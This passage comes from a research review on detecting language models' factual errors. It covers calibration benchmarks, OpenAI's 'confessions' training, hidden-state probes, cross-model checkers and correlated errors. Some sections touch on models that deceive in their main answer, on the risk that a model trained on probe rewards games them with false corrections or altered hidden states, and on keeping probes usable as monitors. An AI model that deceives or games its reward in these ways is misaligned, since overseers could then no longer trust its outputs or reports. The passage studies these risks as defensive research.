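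### Confidence and restraint in successive models

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured refusals and stated confidence on the same questions. In August 2026 they gave 14 models 3,000 questions in four equal groups:

- questions about people, places and works that the researchers had invented
- questions about events after the model's training data end
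- questions about real but obscure facts
- questions about a document from which the researchers had deleted the answer.

A program classified each response as declined, hedged, correct without qualification or wrong without qualification. In a second turn, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers computed calibration error only for unqualified answers, and averaged the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of squaring them.

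Four product lines appear in the results with both an older and a newer model.

| Older → newer model | Declined or hedged | Wrong without qualification | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% → 86% | 11% → 11% | 0.52 → 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | 82% → 74% | 13% → 16% | 0.40 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 28% → 28% | 65% → 63% | 0.70 → 0.37 |
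| Llama 3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 36% → 43% | 56% → 49% | 0.46 → 0.39 |

Calibration improved in all four model lines, but only the Llama models became clearly less likely to give wrong answers without qualification. Claude 5 Sonnet gave slightly more such answers than its predecessor.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration. From the older to the newer Sonnet model, the share of unqualified answers that were correct rose from 29% to 39%, while the calibration error fell by 26 points. Between the two small GPT models, the share rose from 10% to 12% and the error fell by 33 points. The newer models apparently expressed lower confidence in their false answers when asked, but they still gave those answers.

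Şenol and colleagues found no reliable relationship between restraint and calibration across all 14 models, but the small panel leaves much uncertainty. A model's developer seems to matter more than its generation. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest Claude model in the panel, declined or hedged three times as often as GPT-5.4-mini.

The results also show that some frontier models give far fewer unqualified wrong answers than a model similar in size to those in the probe studies. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is about as large as the largest model that Obeso and colleagues probed, gave such answers to 56% of the questions, compared with 16% for Claude 5 Sonnet.

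Two measurement problems limit these comparisons. Human coders checked 560 responses and found that the automatic labels exaggerate the differences between models. Models also interpret a request for confidence differently. The prompt told them to report 0 if they had given no factual answer, but the share of refusals followed by exactly 0 ranged from 7% to 80%. Two of the Claude models mostly reported values such as 95% to 98% after declining, probably meaning that they were confident in the decision to decline. Şenol and colleagues therefore left refusals out of the calibration score. Counting them as answers would make a cautious model look badly overconfident.

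### Low error, good calibration and good detection

None of these scores measures how well anyone could detect a frontier model's errors. A model that makes few errors and is well calibrated can still give no signal that separates its errors from its correct answers, and it can be easy to find every error of a badly calibrated model that makes many. The table shows an invented example of each, with stated confidence as the detection signal.

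| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5% | 50% |
| Confidence when right | 95% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 95% | 90% |
| Calibration error (Scale's formula) | 0 | 64 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, but it is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to tell false answers from correct ones. Model B is far too confident when it is wrong, but rejecting every answer with a confidence below 95% would remove all of its errors and none of its correct answers.

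The improvements on Humanity's Last Exam and in the August 2026 panel could therefore mean that the models' confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, or only that their average confidence is lower. Scale's leaderboard gives only accuracy and calibration error, but Scale collects a confidence rating for each of the 2,500 questions, so it could calculate an AUROC from the same data.

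### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to train a model to report its own failures. It published the work in December 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes it as a proof of concept. After its main answer, the model writes a confession stating whether it broke a rule, took a shortcut or otherwise went wrong. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model that deceives in its main answer still has an incentive to admit this in the confession. The training does not need labels showing whether the model complied with its instructions.

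*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the experiment, gives the following results from five hallucination tests of a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned in this way.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model hallucinated in 42.1% of all cases and confessed to it in 39.2% of all cases, so the confession has a recall of 93% as a detector. Its false-positive rate is 21%, and 78% of confessions were justified. The four outcomes add up to only 95.3%, but even if all the remaining cases were hallucinations without a confession, recall would be 84%.

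This is the most direct evidence of how a frontier model of late 2025 judged its own false statements. It is a version of the asking test described earlier, except that the model judges its answer in the same conversation instead of a new one. The high recall is consistent with Tsui's view that models overlook their own errors because fine-tuning data contain almost no corrections, although OpenAI did not set out to test that explanation.

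Some false confessions may be accurate reports of guessing. A model that guesses a date and happens to be right may still report that it made the date up, and this counts as a false alarm because the answer was correct. It is similarly unclear whether probes detect that an answer is true or that the model recalled it. The published totals do not show how many of the 11% were lucky guesses.

OpenAI also examined why the model sometimes fails to confess. It reports that the model was usually confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not realised that it had made a mistake, and that deliberate deception was seldom the cause. If so, many missed confessions are unrecognised errors under the asking test. OpenAI likewise says that models will not confess to behaviour they do not know is wrong.

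This explanation is the developer's own interpretation, and it covers confession failures in general, including those involving broken rules and shortcuts. A missing confession is weak evidence of what the model registered internally, because the training may not have taught it to confess in that situation. OpenAI could check by resampling the answers behind the missed confessions or by running a probe on the model's hidden states for those answers. An outside researcher with access only to the outputs could resample the answers but could not run the probe.

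If the explanation is right, 7% of the hallucinations in these tests went unrecognised, but that share depends on the test questions. More than 40% of the responses contained a hallucination, so the tests probably prompted many guesses, which are the errors that detectors find most easily. Questions about common misconceptions could give a much higher share.

### Reasoning before the answer

Most leading systems now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning could make errors easier to detect by showing doubts and rejected alternatives that a direct answer would leave out, but it could also make them harder to detect by settling those doubts before the answer begins.

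An example with invented figures illustrates the second effect. A model is unsure whether an event happened in 1997 or 1998. If it answers at once, it gives 1997 a probability of 60% and 1998 a probability of 40%, so a detector that uses token probabilities can pick up the uncertainty. If it reasons first, the reasoning might end with "so the year must be 1998". The final answer then gives 1998 a probability of 99%, and would have given 1997 the same probability if the reasoning had ended with that year.

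The detector's performance now depends heavily on where it gets its signal. The probability of the final answer is almost useless. Sampling several final answers after the same reasoning would give 1998 nearly every time, so semantic entropy would be close to zero. Resampling the reasoning from the beginning would recover the 60:40 split, but it would take much more compute because each sample includes the whole chain of reasoning. A probe on the final answer might do no better than the token probabilities, or it might still detect the doubt expressed earlier in the text.

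Reasoning may also increase the share of unrecognised errors among those left in the final answers. This would happen if it mostly corrects errors that the model can recognise, as step-by-step prompting did for Zhang and colleagues.

The evidence from reasoning models is indirect. Tsui found that these models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own text, which suggests that reasoning helps a model act on a signal it already has. Liu and colleagues' detector worked on Qwen3 text that included the reasoning, so such text carries some signal, but they did not test whether that signal is stronger than the one in direct answers.

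For closed models, the leaderboards only compare different amounts of reasoning. On the September version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at the next setting up. In April, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% and 57% at the same two settings. Increasing reasoning beyond the "high" setting therefore made almost no difference to factual recall. Neither result compares reasoning with no reasoning, and the August 2026 panel cannot provide that comparison because Şenol and colleagues excluded every response that used reasoning.

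OpenAI reports that confessions remained effective when the model had produced its original answer without any chain of thought, which hints that detection need not depend on visible reasoning. In a follow-up, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring, but they call the comparison preliminary. A direct test would ask one frontier model the same factual questions with and without reasoning, and report an AUROC for each signal at each stage.

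## What this means for using detectors on capable systems

A claim that a detector leaves unflagged is less likely to be false than an average claim, but how much less depends on the kinds of error the model makes. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Under the asking test, the model is asked about each false claim in a new session. It rejects 20, which count as recognised errors, and accepts 30, which count as unrecognised. A detector finds 90% of the recognised errors and 30% of the unrecognised ones, and it wrongly flags 10% of the true claims.

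| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised errors | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Unrecognised errors | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 27 errors and misses 23, and about 22% of the claims it flags are false. About 2.6% of the unflagged claims are false, roughly half the rate among all claims. The model does not recognise 21 of the 23 missed errors as false, so asking it to confirm its unflagged claims would catch very few more errors.

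The risk of a missed error grows with the length of the answer. If errors were independent, an answer with 20 claims and no flags would still have a 41% chance of containing at least one false claim. Errors tend to cluster, which probably lowers that figure, but the absence of flags is still weak evidence that a long answer is entirely correct.

If the next version of the model made none of the 20 recognised errors but still made the other 30, its error rate would fall from 5% to 3%. The share of unflagged claims that are false would fall only from 2.6% to 2.3%, so someone who relied only on unflagged claims would hardly notice the improvement. The share of flags that are correct would drop from 22% to about 8%.

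### Adding a second model as a reader

Another model may have learned a fact that the first one got wrong. Tan and colleagues use this in their cross-model probe, which combines the score s_M from a probe on the generating model with the score s_V from a probe on a second model:

score = (1 − λ)·s_M + λ·s_V

The weight λ sets how much the second model influences the score, and is chosen on held-out data. At 0 the second model has no influence, and at 1 the score depends on it alone. If the first probe gives "Arctic fox" a 0.3 chance of being wrong and the second gives it 0.9, setting λ to 0.5 produces a score of 0.6.

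Adding a probe on Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on trivia. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the average rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same one. These gains are about twice as large as those on inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors were still harder to detect, even with the second model.

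The next table shows how the choice of second model affected detection of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 0.825.

| Second model | Best λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

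Larger readers did better, as they did when Obeso and colleagues ran probes on other models' text. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reader, adding the generating model's own probe did not improve the score. At each size, the combined score was slightly better with the Llama reader than with the Qwen one, which suggests that a reader from another family is more useful. However, these differences are small and come from one dataset.

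The method takes fairly little compute, because the second model reads the answer only once. Tan and colleagues note that methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra generations per question. For a closed system, outsiders can compute only s_V.

No stronger model exists to read the answers of the most capable systems. In the main tests by Tan and colleagues, the model reading the answers was always larger than the one generating them. The two smaller readers in the table, which had a little under half as many parameters as the generating model, raised the AUROC by only 0.011 and 0.020. Nobody has shown what a much weaker reader would add to a frontier developer's own probe.

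### Whether strong models make the same mistakes

A second model also helps less as a checker if it makes the same errors as the first. The overlap between the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B was only 9.6%, which is encouraging, but larger comparisons suggest that errors become more alike as models improve.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

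Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression on the 71 models predicts 52% agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74% between two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Buying models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

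Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that takes account of accuracy and probabilities:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is how often two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the right option the same average probability as the real pair does and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the real pair agrees no more than this, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. κ was higher among the more accurate models on both test sets.

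Both studies use a baseline that assumes all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option accounts for 80% of the mistakes on a question and two others account for 10% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each question from the answers of other models. Wrong answer keys could also inflate the trend, because two accurate models that both give the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

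Tempting wrong options are a problem when choosing a second reader, whatever they imply about how similar models are. A reader that would have chosen the same wrong option may not know any fact that contradicts it, although its hidden states could still show some doubt.

The 9.6% overlap is compatible with these higher figures because it is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions Llama answered correctly. If Llama were wrong on 20% of the questions where Qwen made these errors, and gave Qwen's answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 12%. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice ones.

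Later tests found similar problems when several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two replies is better. Errors by frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, while errors by a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

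N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. All six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so their votes were worth about 1.9 independent ones. A frontier judge paired with an open-weight judge would also be worth about 1.9. The formula assumes that every judge is equally accurate, so it overstates the value of adding a weak one. Still, it suggests that a weaker model with different errors can be a better second reader than another frontier model.

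Evidence from other tasks is weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude were sometimes confidently wrong in the same way on difficult science questions, but the test had only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If error means the forecast minus the outcome, some correlation is inevitable because the models were all predicting the same events.

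Shared errors also affect models that directly judge whether an answer is correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This method overrated less accurate models by accepting wrong answers that matched the key, and underrated more accurate models by rejecting correct answers that did not. A weak judge checking a frontier model could therefore raise many false alarms. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

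### Declining to answer

The simplest response to a claim flagged by a detector is to withhold it. Obeso and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B on SimpleQA. They ran a LoRA probe as the model wrote, stopped the answer when any token's score passed a threshold, and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right.

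Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but Obeso and colleagues report that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for users who expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

Whether to withhold flagged claims depends on how harmful an error is. In the example of 1,000 claims, withholding everything the detector flags removes 27 false claims and 95 true ones. This is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good. That could easily be the case for drug doses, but probably not for film trivia.

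Some recent frontier models may decline more selectively than this. In the earlier rough estimate, Gemini 4 Carbon avoided about 27 of 32 errors by declining, but lost 9 of 68 correct answers. The two systems answered different questions, so the comparison does not show that training a model to decline works better than using a probe to decide when it should.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered, on easier questions. Its probe reads the hidden states of the question before the model writes an answer. Rejecting the 20% of trivia questions with the lowest scores raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, and rejecting 60% raised it to 97.7%. These figures are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives the same model's accuracy on the same dataset as 56.7%. It also reports an area of 0.875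 under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions kept, which is too small for a curve through those points.

### Outside checks and routing

Checking a claim against an outside source can catch an error whether or not the model recognises it. A search can show that a birth date is wrong even if the model gives the same date in every sample and for every rewording of the question. Searching works less well for obscure facts with no accessible source, and for misconceptions that the sources repeat.

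The main drawback of searching for evidence on each claim is that it is too slow for checking text as a model writes it. Obeso and colleagues describe systems that split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each and have a language model assess the results. One sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches.

Outside checkers also make mistakes. The next table applies the error rates of Obeso and colleagues' web-search labeller (80.6% recall and a 15.8% false positive rate) to the 1,000 claims from the earlier example. It also shows the effect of routing, which here means sending the slower checker only the claims that the detector flags.

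| | Detector alone | Check every claim | Check only flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked by search | 0 | 1,000 | 122 |
| False claims marked | 27 | 40 | 22 |
| True claims marked | 95 | 150 | 15 |
| Share of marks that are right | 22% | 21% | 59% |
| False claims left unmarked | 23 | 10 | 28 |

Checking every claim finds the most errors, but it marks even more true claims than the detector does. Routing needs about an eighth as many searches, and the claims it marks are much more likely to be false, but it misses 28 errors, including all 23 that the detector missed. Routing is therefore a good way to reduce false alarms, but finding unrecognised errors requires checking some unflagged claims too, perhaps those that would do the most harm if they were false.

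The table assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If a detector was trained on labels from the same checker, both may wrongly flag the same true claims as false, and routing would remove fewer false alarms.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose routing whole questions instead of claims. Their probe runs as the model starts answering, and a high risk score would send the question to a stronger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a system that searches for documents. The probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation the model needs to produce one token. The version that uses only the question had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87 across four question sets and three models.

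Bhatnagar and colleagues present detection scores and rejection curves, but no results for a complete routed system, so the gain in final accuracy is unknown. They say their method detects missing knowledge but cannot detect errors learned from wrong training data or logical errors in reasoning. A router that relied on this method would let answers with those errors through without a check.

The researchers expect the method to work better on frontier models. But AUROC rose on only one of their two test datasets when they went from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 32-billion-parameter one. The area under the rejection curve rose on both datasets, though that measure also increases when the model itself becomes more accurate.

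### Rewarding a model for a probe's scores

Developers can also use probes during training, so that a model learns to make fewer errors or to correct them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma-3-12B at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their system has four steps:

1. A probe finds factual claims in the model's text as the model writes.
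2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false and flags those with a score above 0.7.
3. In a separate context, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim.
4. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards the model for high scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Using it directly as the reward would have cost an estimated $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, compared with about $3,818 for the probes.

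The complete system, choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections each time, reduced hallucinations by 58% on held-out prompts. The trained model alone accounted for only 10 percentage points of this. Inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing accounted for 35 points, partly because later claims no longer built on the original mistake. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

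The flagging probes missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations. The system corrected or retracted 58% of those it detected, so it dealt with about a third of the total.

A well-known risk of this kind of training is that the model learns to alter its hidden states to score well without becoming more accurate. Goodfire's blog post on the work, *Features as Rewards*, explains the main safeguard. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so changing the trained model's hidden states cannot raise the reward. Prasad and colleagues also kept the flagging probes out of the reward, which left those probes usable as monitors.

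They then checked the trained model for unwanted effects. It made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become less specific. Its results on standard tests were similar, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The reward probes worked as well on its hidden states as on the original's.

The frozen copy does not prevent the model from learning to write false corrections that the probes score highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so any errors it consistently overlooked would be missing from the 58% figure. The reward also gives the model no reason to fix a claim that the flagging probe misses. In the extreme case, training would remove every error the probe can find, and the probe would detect none of the remaining errors.

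A small experiment suggests that an accurate probe can still be a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. The model was tiny and the task was not factual recall, but the result shows that a high AUROC on a model's existing answers is weak evidence of how the probe will behave once training pushes the model towards high scores.

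### Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's published score applies to the model, questions and mix of errors in the original test. Any of these can change when a developer updates the model, so the detector needs a new test after each update, even if the detector itself hasn't changed. Goodfire's probes kept working after further training of the same model, but that result covers only one model and one training method. For models used as judges, Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of judge and judged model on questions with known answers.

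Results for each class of error are more useful than one overall figure. Like overall AUROC, overall recall is an average over the classes, weighted by their shares of the errors. In the example of 1,000 claims, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. If a new model's errors were 20% recognised and 80% unrecognised, and recall within each class stayed the same, overall recall would fall to 42%. A tester can compare this prediction with the new result to see whether the mix of errors explains a decline.

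A report on a detector should also name the test used to define each class of error. Resampling is a practical test because it needs no access to the model's internals, but a report that uses it should not treat semantic entropy as representative of detectors in general.

Testers need to report precision at the base rate of false claims in actual use. On a balanced test set, 84% of the example detector's flags would be right, but only 22% would be if 5% of claims were false. Testers can measure the base rate by checking a random sample of the claims users receive. The sample has to include unflagged claims, because checking only flagged ones doesn't show how many errors the detector misses.

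These samples need to be large. If 2.6% of unflagged claims are false, a sample of 100 has a 7% chance of containing no errors. Measuring the 30% recall on unrecognised errors to within five percentage points (with 95% confidence) would take about 320 such errors. At three per 100 claims, finding that many would mean checking more than 10,000 claims.

The labels must also become more accurate as models improve. When 5% of claims are false, a labeller with the error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured would mark about 190 of 1,000 claims as false, and only 40 of those marks would be right. A detector tested against these labels would be scored mostly on whether it agreed with the labeller's mistakes. If people rechecked every claim marked false, they would correct most of these mistakes, but they would miss the 10 false claims that the labeller accepted unless they also rechecked a sample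 of the rest.
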